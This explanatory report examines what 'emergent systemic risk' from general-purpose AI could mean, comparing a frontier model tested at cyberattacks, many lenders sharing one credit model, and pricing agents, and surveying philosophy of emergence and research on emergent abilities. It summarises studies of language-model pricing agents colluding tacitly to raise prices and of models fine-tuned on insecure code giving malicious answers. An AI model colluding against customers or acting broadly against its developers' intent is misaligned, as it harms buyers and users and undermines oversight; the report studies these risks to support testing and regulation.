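# Defining emergent systemic risk from general-purpose AI models

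## Models, systems and three cases a definition must sort

Some researchers use "emergent systemic risk" for large-scale harm arising from how many artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave together. The phrase has no agreed definition, and both "emergent" and "systemic" are ambiguous. "Emergent" can describe a property that nobody could derive from a system's parts, that the parts produce by interacting, that appears suddenly, or that nobody expected. "Systemic" can mean very large, arising from how a system's parts connect, or, in the European Union's AI Act, specific to the most capable models.

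The ambiguity raises three questions. What do "emergent" and "systemic" each mean? Does an emergent harm differ from one that nobody anticipated? Does the combined term describe anything that neither word describes alone?

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a large set of numbers and a design for computing with them. Developers produce the numbers by deep learning, in which they run large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units and adjust the strength of the connections between units until the outputs improve. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks. The legal definition in the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires that a model show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be capable of being built into a variety of other products.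 The tasks can all belong to one field. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts a biology model as general-purpose if it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and generate treatment plans.

People usually use a model through a system, meaning one or more models plus the other parts that make a working product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

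The distinction between models and systems is less clear than that example suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which describe a model only by its relation to a system. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system.

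Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish models from systems. In the AlienChat case, a Chinese court convicted the developers of a chatbot application for producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that parts of the application had elicited the behaviour. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosure mechanisms, but Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model.

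An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It uses tools, creates files, acts on the web or hands tasks to other agents. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

A population of deployed agents is distinct from a single model or system. It forms when many firms each deploy their own agent and the agents interact in the same market or on the same network, without anyone having chosen the combination. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act covers such a population. The closest is the definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which mentions interaction with other AI systems.

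### Harm, hazard, risk and the level of description

Harm is damage or loss to people, property or the environment. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm; Gipiškis and colleagues use "risk source" for essentially the same idea. The AI Act and most technical standards define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If a lender's scoring model underestimates how often restaurants default, the flaw is the hazard, the bad loans are the harm, and the risk depends on how likely and how large those losses are.

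The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing €10 billion and a 1-in-10 yearly chance of losing €100 million both come to an expected loss of €10 million a year. The Act's wording does not require multiplication, though, and a regulator may reasonably worry more about the rare catastrophe.

Every risk also has a level. The component level covers individual parts, such as a model, an agent or a firm, and the system level covers the whole that these parts form when connected. The levels are relative, since a model is a component of a chatbot, the chatbot is a component of a bank's operations, and the bank is a component of the financial system. Anyone making a claim about "the system" therefore has to specify which one they mean.

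In a group of 100 lenders, each might have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If they all have a single common cause, the chance is 1%. Each lender's risk is the same in both cases, as is the average of one failure per year, so the difference appears only at the level of the whole group. Central banks routinely distinguish risks to individual firms from risks to the system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that risks to the financial system can arise even where supervisors manage the risks at each firm well.

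### Three reference cases

**The single-model case.** An attacker gains access to one highly capable model and directs it at software that hospitals and power companies run. The model finds an unknown flaw, writes the code to exploit it, and helps the attacker break into hundreds of networks within days. The abilities needed for such an attack already exist. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had not released, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers explicitly directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could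 barely complete beginners' exercises. These were controlled evaluations, not a real campaign against hospitals, but they show that the danger in this case comes from the abilities of one model, which a tester can measure with no other AI system present.

**The shared-model case.** The 100 lenders all buy the same model to decide who gets credit. The model underestimates the risk of lending to one kind of business, so every lender lends too much to that kind of business at too low a price, and the loans go bad at all the lenders at once. The lenders have a common exposure, meaning that they fail together because they depend on the same thing, not because one has harmed another. The Bank of England describes how common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misprice credit. It also notes that around half the firms in its 2024 survey reported only a partial understanding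 of the AI technologies they used. This remains a scenario. A year later the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that, on the evidence so far, financial firms had not adopted the more advanced forms of AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly.

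**The interaction case.** Several sellers on an online marketplace each use an agent built on a language model to set prices, with instructions to earn as much as possible over the long run. The agents never exchange messages. Each one observes its rivals' prices, finds that undercutting them provokes cuts in return, and stops undercutting. Prices settle above the level that competition would normally produce, and customers pay the difference. A tester who examined any one agent alone would see competent software following lawful instructions.

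*Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that repricing programs, which are simpler than language-model agents, are already widespread on platforms such as Amazon Marketplace. It also cites experiments in which simple trial-and-error learning programs reached high prices without explicit communication. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which language-model agents colluded across many variations in their instructions, but adds that real deployments are too recent to yield public data at scale. In the paper's theoretical model, high prices are harder to sustain when the agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting now. Agents in a real market may well differ more than agents in a laboratory, so the experiments may overstate how readily agents would collude in practice.

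### One pair of labels, several reasons

People have called all three cases emergent or systemic, but not for the same reasons.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the single-model case. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for its cyber skills, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "Emerged" here means that the skills were a side effect. Bengio and colleagues instead call a capability emergent if it arises unexpectedly during training and is hard to predict even with full information about how the training works. A side effect need not meet that condition, since an engineer could well foresee that a model with better programming skills will also be better at breaking programs.

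The attack on the hospitals counts as a systemic risk in EU law because of the scale of the harm and the power of the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for developers names cyber offence as one of four specified systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues classify cyberattacks as malicious use and reserve "systemic" for the effects of widespread deployment, such as those on labour markets and human autonomy, so the same attack is not a systemic risk under their classification.

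The shared-model case counts as systemic because of the number of institutions it affects. The terminology can mislead here, since Hacker and colleagues classify the case under "single-model systemic risks" because one model underlies many applications. They also describe systemic risk in general as "an emergent property of high-order connectivity", which fits poorly with 100 lenders whose only connection is a common supplier.

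In the pricing-agent case, "emergent" refers to what arises from interaction between agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises research on whether agents reach high prices without anyone having designed them to collude. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) similarly treats systemic risks as emergent when they arise from the full complexity of interacting AI. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) joins "emergent" and "systemic" most directly. It proposes an "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", a boundary beyond which the collective behaviour of models becomes unstable even though each model remains aligned with what people intend. The proposal is conceptual and has not yet been validated experimentally. It is doubtful that the pricing case counts as "systemic", because a few sellers overcharging for kettles would harm buyers but is unlikely to threaten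 society.

The choice of meaning affects what to test and whom to hold responsible. If systemic risk depends on what the most advanced models can do, it is natural to test each model and hold its developer responsible. The AI Act takes this approach, which suits the single-model case well.

Examining a model's abilities suits the other two cases badly. A hundred lenders can use the same ordinary model with a modest error, and an examination of its abilities would not reveal how many customers it has. Somebody has to look at the financial system as a whole. Breeden describes doing this through scenario analysis, system-wide stress tests, and simulations of whether AI agents trading in financial markets would herd, meaning act alike and so make a shock worse. Responsibility also shifts. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which brings it under the oversight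 of the financial regulators, but as of April 2026 it had not designated any.

To test the pricing agents, the tester would have to run several of them together and choose which ones, since the result may depend on the mix. Deciding who should answer for the outcome is even harder, because each seller can show that its own agent passed its tests, and no seller told its agent to collude.

### "Emerging" is not "emergent"

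"Emerging" and "emergent" risks are also easy to confuse. An emerging risk is newly appearing. An emergent risk, in the sense that matters for the interaction case, arises at the system level from how the parts behave together. A new kind of AI-written scam email is an emerging risk but need not be an emergent one. Bank runs are centuries old, but they are emergent because they arise from depositors reacting to one another.

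Policy texts often use the two words interchangeably. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) advises organisations to identify and track "emergent risks" without defining the term, and on the same page promises to address "new risks as they emerge". NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) refers to "existing and emergent risks", a contrast that makes sense only if emergent means new. Yet it also recommends tracking "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", which suggests that emergent means something other than new or unanticipated. Neither text resolves this, but NIST is now revising the framework and could define the term.

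The meaning of "emerging" also varies. Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and say that some are already causing documented harm. The Bank of England uses "emerging" for systemic risks when there is considerable uncertainty about their timing and size.

An organisation that follows NIST's advice and reads "emergent" as "new" will keep a list of recent incidents and update it as reports come in. If it reads the word as "arising at the system level", it has to put several agents into a simulated market and observe their prices. The list of incidents would include the pricing agents only after somebody noticed that customers were overpaying.

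## What emergence means in philosophy and complexity science

George Henry Lewes introduced "emergence" as a technical term in philosophy in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes emergent phenomena as arising from underlying processes and yet being somehow autonomous from them, and most people who use the word want to combine these two ideas. A tornado, for example, consists of air, water and dust, but it has its own path and strength, and a forecaster can track it without knowing any particle physics.

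The two ideas are difficult to reconcile, because if the parts determine everything about the whole, it is hard to see what autonomy the whole has left. Philosophers and complexity scientists have proposed several incompatible answers, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) still treats what emergence is as an open question.

### Strong emergence

The British philosopher C. D. Broad gave a very demanding definition in 1925. For Broad, when parts in a particular arrangement form a whole, a property of that whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave in isolation or in other wholes. Chemistry was the favourite example of the time. On this view, a chemist who knew everything about hydrogen and oxygen separately, and about every compound of them except water, still could not work out what water is like.

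Broad held that the same parts in the same arrangement always give the same emergent property, so a scientist can discover the connection by observation and state it as a law. But he denied that anything more basic explains the law. This view lost support soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to explain such laws in more basic terms.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the low-level domain. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. In his view, a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce everything else, including the facts of biology and economics, from a complete list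 of the facts about physics and consciousness.

Bedau also uses the label "strong emergence", but for a property whose causal powers do not come from the powers of the parts and can affect those parts. Bedau accepts that this is logically possible but finds no science that needs it. In 1997, defenders of strong emergence were still citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most of them about 25 years old.

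Carroll and Parola (2024) raise a further difficulty in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*. If a theory of the parts gives wrong predictions about the whole, the natural conclusion is that the theory is wrong or incomplete, and if its predictions are right, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts. They find one consistent possibility that avoids this difficulty, in which extra variables exist but make a difference only when very many parts come together, though nothing in current physics suggests that such variables exist.

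Software leaves even less room for strong emergence, because anyone with the pricing agents' code, parameters, random numbers and all their input data could rerun the whole market and get the same prices.

### Two senses of "weak"

Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are *unexpected*, given the principles governing the low-level domain. In an older note attached to the paper, he calls emergence "a psychological property" that depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and how hard the observer finds it to deduce the phenomenon from those principles. The same pattern can therefore be weakly emergent for a newcomer but not for an expert.

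Bedau wants a definition of emergence that does not depend on an observer. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he starts from a very broad notion called nominal emergence. A property is nominally emergent if the whole can have it but the parts are the wrong kind of thing to have it. For example, a circle has a shape, but the points that make it up do not. This notion includes almost everything. Chalmers also objects that, by this standard, filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties.

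To exclude the easy cases, the definition needs a further condition. Wimsatt (2022), in *Aggregativity*, excludes every property for which the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt calls these properties aggregative, and they have to meet four conditions:

1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping one for an equivalent part, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
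3. Taking the system apart and putting it back together leaves the property unchanged.
4. The parts combine linearly, without reinforcing or inhibiting one another.

The mass of a pile of bricks meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity, but the bricks' ability to span a doorway does not, because it depends on their being arranged as an arch. An engineer can explain why the arch stands, so a whole's property can be emergent in Wimsatt's sense and still be explained by its parts.

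In the shared-model case, whether the risk is aggregative depends on which property the analyst picks. The total loss of the 100 lenders is aggregative because it is the sum of their separate losses, but the chance that all of them fail in the same year is not, because it depends on whether their failures have a common cause.

Bedau's condition is stricter. A system-level state is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the facts about the parts and the rules that govern them, but only by simulation. To simulate a system is to apply its rules to every part, one step at a time, until the state appears. If a formula or any other shortcut gives the answer sooner, the state is not weakly emergent. The lenders' joint risk fails this test because anyone who knows how their failures are related can calculate it in one line.

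The condition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut tomorrow, it would show that the property had never been weakly emergent. Faster computers would not change whether a property is weakly emergent either. Bedau imagines a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human and points out that it would still have to go through every step, even though its answer would look instantaneous to us.

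### The Game of Life, step by step

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It takes place on an infinite grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every time step, all the cells update at once by the same rule:

- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
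- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

The rule involves only a cell and its neighbours, and the cells don't move. The diagram below shows how a pattern of five living cells, called a glider, changes when all other cells are dead. A # marks a living cell.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
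. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell die because each has only one living neighbour. The other three survive because each has two or three. Two dead cells, one at the left end of the second row and one in the middle of the fourth, come alive because each has exactly three living neighbours. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell further right and one cell further down.

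Since the rule is the same everywhere on the grid, the cycle must repeat. If a glider meets nothing on the way, its top cell moves from column *x* and row *y* to column *x* + *k* and row *y* + *k* in 4*k* steps. After 4,000 steps, the glider has moved 1,000 cells diagonally. This regularity describes the glider, although the rule is stated only in terms of cells.

Chalmers uses gliders as an example of weak emergence because someone who knew only the rule might well not expect them. By Bedau's definition, a lone glider's movement is not weakly emergent, because we can work out its position at any later time from four steps and a short argument.

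A different pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, is much harder to predict. It grows irregularly, scatters debris and throws off gliders, and there is no obvious way to tell from the starting cells whether it will grow forever. People ran it and found that after 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

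Anyone who has read the previous paragraph expects the R pentomino to stop growing, so for that reader the result is no longer weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense. It is still weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because the only known derivation takes 1,103 steps.

Bedau admits to knowing no proof that rules out a short cut for the R pentomino, and says the claim that none exists rests on evidence. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can act as a computer able to run any algorithm, so no single method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This leaves open whether a short cut exists for any particular pattern.

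### Objections to Bedau's definition

**The boundary between simulation and other reasoning is unclear.** An observer who runs the R pentomino for 1,103 steps can conclude that it has stopped growing for good only by also recognizing that what remains consists of blocks, which never change, and blinkers, which flip between two shapes. That is ordinary mathematical reasoning about all future steps, which no finite simulation could replace, so the derivation is only partly simulation. A defender of Bedau can answer that the reasoning becomes possible only once the simulation has reached step 1,103.

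A related problem is that a short cut might exist for one choice of parts and time steps and not for another. The rules of the Game of Life specify both, but an analyst of a market has to choose whether the parts are firms, agents or individual lines of code. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels.

Bedau also concedes that there is no sharp line and describes a spectrum. Some properties can in principle be derived without simulation, but in practice people have to simulate them. Others require a feasible simulation, and others require one that is unfeasible or infinitely long. A further proposal treats all emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation requires. The lone glider, which takes four steps, then ranks very low, and the R pentomino ranks much higher. This avoids drawing a line, although the ranking may depend on the formal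 system used for the derivation.

**The definition confuses emergence with complexity.** Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, point out that the systems people most want to call emergent have regularities at the higher level. Gliders move diagonally, and an ant's role in the colony roughly predicts what it will do. Knowing such a regularity lets someone predict the system without simulating every cell or ant, which seems to be the kind of short cut that Bedau's definition forbids. If so, the definition would apply only to chaotic systems with no interesting higher level.

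The reply distinguishes between using a higher-level law and deriving it. Bedau discusses a variant of the Game of Life in which a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Patterns in this variant quickly collapse into a few small, stable remnants. An experienced observer can predict the collapse from having watched many patterns, in the way people know that a rock can break a window, but nobody derived it from the rule for cells. Thorén and Gerlee suggest a repair along these lines, which is to ask whether the *rules* at the higher level can be derived without simulation. I think this captures what complexity scientists are after, but it changes what the definition applies to.

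Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the definition is too broad. Most starting patterns lead to a jumble of living and dead cells that can be derived only by simulation, but few people would call such a jumble an emergent phenomenon. Berenstain therefore adds a second condition, that the system-level state must be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing every cell. Bedau is less troubled by the definition's breadth, holding that weak emergence is supposed to be common and that it is the scientist's job to pick out the interesting cases.

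**Weak emergence may be only epistemic.** The philosopher Jessica Wilson treats emergence as a matter of what exists. Her *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) describes emergent things as depending on lower-level things while being partly autonomous from them, both in what they are and in what they cause. Having to simulate a pattern to predict it does not show that the pattern has this autonomy. A weakly emergent pattern could still be nothing more than its cells, and "emergent" would then describe only how hard the pattern is to work out.

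Bedau's *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* returns to this charge and recasts weak emergence in terms of explanations that cannot be compressed. Berenstain draws a comparison with mathematics. Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the real numbers, and nobody blames this on the limits of human intelligence. Likewise, if no possible reasoner could predict a system's behavior without simulating it, the obstacle belongs to the system. The comparison works only where the obstacle has been proven, which it has not been for the R pentomino. Wilson's deeper point also survives, because the need for simulation can be an objective fact without giving the pattern any causal power of its own. A risk analyst can leave that dispute open, because the simulation is necessary either way.

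### Coarse-graining and screening off

Carroll and Parola ask whether the whole has a workable description of its own, rather than how hard it is to get from the parts to the whole. To coarse-grain a system is to replace its detailed description with a few system-level quantities. Many detailed states then correspond to one coarse state, so information is lost, and this usually makes prediction impossible. Carroll and Parola define emergence as the case in which the few remaining quantities can still be used to predict their own future values.

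For example, an astronomer can predict the Earth's orbit from the position and momentum of its centre of mass and those of the other bodies in the solar system, without tracking individual particles.

To state the condition exactly, let *a* be a detailed state and let Φ be the map that turns it into a coarse state. Let *E*ₐ be the rule that moves the detailed state forward in time, and *E*ᵦ the rule that does the same for the coarse state. The coarse description is emergent if

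Φ(*E*ₐ(*a*)) = *E*ᵦ(Φ(*a*)).

The left side is the result of running the full system forward and then coarse-graining. The right side is the prediction made by coarse-graining first and then using only the coarse quantities. The two must agree, at least approximately, within some stated range of conditions.

A lone glider satisfies this. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the detailed description takes a million bits, one per cell. The coarse description takes about 24 bits, enough to give the glider's position, direction and current shape (one of four). Running all the cells for four steps and then locating the glider gives the same answer as moving its position one cell along the diagonal. If the glider collides with another pattern, the coarse description is no longer enough to predict what happens.

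Real systems often involve chance, so a version with probabilities is more useful. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) supplies one. Let *X* be the detailed state of the system and *Z* the coarse state computed from it. Then *Z* is emergent if

P(future of *Z* | past of *Z*, past of *X*) = P(future of *Z* | past of *Z*).

Once a forecaster knows the past of the coarse quantities, learning every detail about the parts does not improve the forecast of those quantities. Philosophers say the coarse past *screens off* the details. In information theory, this condition is I(past of *X*; future of *Z* | past of *Z*) = 0, where I is the information one quantity carries about another.

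The condition has some trivial solutions. If *Z* never changes, like the number of sellers in a market with fixed membership, no extra detail can improve the forecast. If *Z* is the whole of *X*, there is no extra detail. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, deal with the second case by requiring that the coarse variables be more efficiently predictable than the detailed ones. The first case calls for judgement about which quantities matter, and in risk analysis these are usually the ones that measure harm.

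This account and Bedau's can classify the same system in opposite ways. Carroll and Parola count the lone glider as emergent because it has a simple law of its own, and it fails Bedau's test for much the same reason. The R pentomino passes Bedau's test, but nobody has a short list of quantities that predicts its first 1,103 steps. Bedau's definition concerns deriving the whole from its parts, whereas coarse-graining concerns predicting the later state of the whole from its present state. A system can have a shortcut for one and not the other.

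Carroll and Parola also avoid appealing to surprise, because it varies from person to person. They look instead at how complicated the map Φ is. The map for the density of a fluid is simple, since a physicist counts the particles in a unit volume and multiplies by their mass. The map for a glider is more complicated, since defining a glider takes little less than a list of its cells. They suggest that people tend to find emergent behaviour surprising when the map is complicated. Some coarse quantities also have no particular location among the parts. Their example is a treaty between states, and a tacit understanding among pricing agents might be another.

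### Which senses a risk analyst could apply

Strong emergence is of no practical use in defining systemic risk, because an analyst would have to show that a harm cannot be deduced from lower-level facts even in principle, and there is no reason to believe this is true of software. Chalmers's weak sense is usable only if the analyst specifies an observer and a date, and it then describes what that observer knew at the time. Nominal emergence is easy to establish, but almost any harm would qualify.

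A tester can check Wimsatt's conditions with inexpensive experiments. The tester can run each pricing agent against a rival whose price never changes, then put the agents together and compare the results. The tester can also swap one agent for another that performed equally well alone, or double the number of agents. If the overcharge appears only in certain combinations, it is not aggregative.

Bedau's sense needs more care to apply, because part of the interaction case has a short cut. Suppose that *n* identical sellers share a profit of *M* per period at a high price, so that each earns *M*/*n*. A seller who undercuts the others takes all of *M* once and then earns nothing, because they retaliate permanently. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a seller places today on a euro of next period's profit. Keeping to the high price is worth (*M*/*n*)/(1 − δ), which is at least *M*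 whenever δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

An economist can therefore show by hand that high prices are *sustainable*, so that fact is not weakly emergent. The formula does not show whether five particular agents built on language models will ever reach those prices, or how long they will take. The practical way to find out is to run the agents together. An analyst who calls the outcome weakly emergent should say which simpler calculations were tried and failed, since a proof that none would work is unlikely to be available.

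Coarse-graining becomes useful once the agents are in operation. A regulator could forecast next month's average price twice, first from past average prices alone and then with every agent's instructions and logs added. If the second forecast is no better, the regulator can monitor the market using average prices alone. If it is clearly better, perhaps because the logs show that one agent is about to start a price war, the average price leaves out information the regulator needs. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) recommends fixing the acceptable error in advance, which matters here because in any real market the logs will improve the forecast at least slightly.

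## What AI researchers call emergent in a single model

Researchers who study language models, which learn to predict text, use "emergent" in three ways, all of which concern a single model. They apply it to abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, to abilities that nobody trained a model to have, and, since 2025, to a broad change in a model's behaviour after narrow training.

### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

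*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models pass some threshold size, then rises well above that level. The paper argues that this rise could not be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

Three-digit addition is a well-known example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Yet a model's average error in predicting text, which researchers call its loss, falls so regularly with size that developers can forecast it. Ganguli and colleagues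 compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

A task that a model fails at one size may also become possible at a larger size. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. As Wei and colleagues recount, Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. Factors other than size also matter. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where the largest GPT-3 model, though bigger, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

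### How a metric can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose that each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that an answer of *L* tokens counts only if every token is right. The model then scores a point with probability *p*ᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens:

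| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The chance per token rises by the same amount in each row, and the number of wrong tokens falls just as steadily. The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A researcher who gave the weakest of these models 100 questions would probably see no correct answers and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

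The same reasoning accounts for much of the jump in addition accuracy. If a sum counts as correct only when all three digits are correct, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Per-digit accuracy therefore rises by roughly 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by roughly 13 points per doubling after that. The calculation is rough, because carrying makes the digits depend on one another and some sums have four digits, but it gives a fairly steady increase instead of a sudden jump.

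Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring, counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. Performance then improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced similar jumps in image-processing models by choosing a suitable threshold.

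This shows that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump in the model. It does not rule out real jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers some evidence of real jumps. It plots exam performance against a model's loss instead of its size, and finds a turning point under two continuous metrics as well as under ordinary accuracy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time, which would be unlikely if scoring were the only cause.

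Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. The scoring argument does not support this, because it compares separately trained models of different sizes, while Schaeffer's claim depends on how the units inside one model combine. Performance can improve smoothly with model size even if shuffling the connections inside a model would stop it working.

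*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a strict metric but climbs steadily under a finer one. For risk, the answer depends on whether partial success does any harm. Suppose an attack on a hospital network has ten steps and fails if any step fails. The table then applies to the attack, with steps in place of tokens, and the jump from 11% to 60% is a real increase in danger. The strict metric is the right one for measuring that danger, though the finer metric is better for anticipating it.

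Even when progress is smooth, forecasts have a wide margin of error. If the forecast chance of success at each step is 0.90, give or take 0.05, the chance of completing all ten steps could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Wei and colleagues found a similar limit on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved in small models while their scores were still close to chance, but this early sign of progress did not show at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

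### Abilities that nobody trained for

Researchers may also call an ability emergent because it was not a target of training. For example, developers train a language model to predict text, and it also learns to translate, write programs or answer legal questions. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software is another example.

Whether an ability is emergent in this sense does not depend on whether it appears suddenly. GPT-3 set a record on a trivia test without training specific to that test, but Wei and colleagues note that performance on such tests rose along a smooth, predictable curve. Conversely, when researchers trained models specifically to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition, the technique helped only models with at least 40 million parameters, so the benefit had a threshold even though they were training for it.

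Unintended abilities are hard to list in advance because a model accepts requests on any subject. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, so the game's operator had in effect released the whole range of GPT-3's abilities. Smooth performance curves do not help anticipate such abilities, because nobody plots a curve for an ability they have not thought to test.

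### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow bad habit could misalign it broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

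*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which experimenters presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code cannot be the whole cause. The apparent intention behind them also seems to matter.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned responses as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the experimenters selected because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

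Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. Any extra training can weaken a model's good behaviour, so they also trained a copy of each model on secure code and measured the difference. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the other 12 did so in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared, so a developer could have stopped training there.

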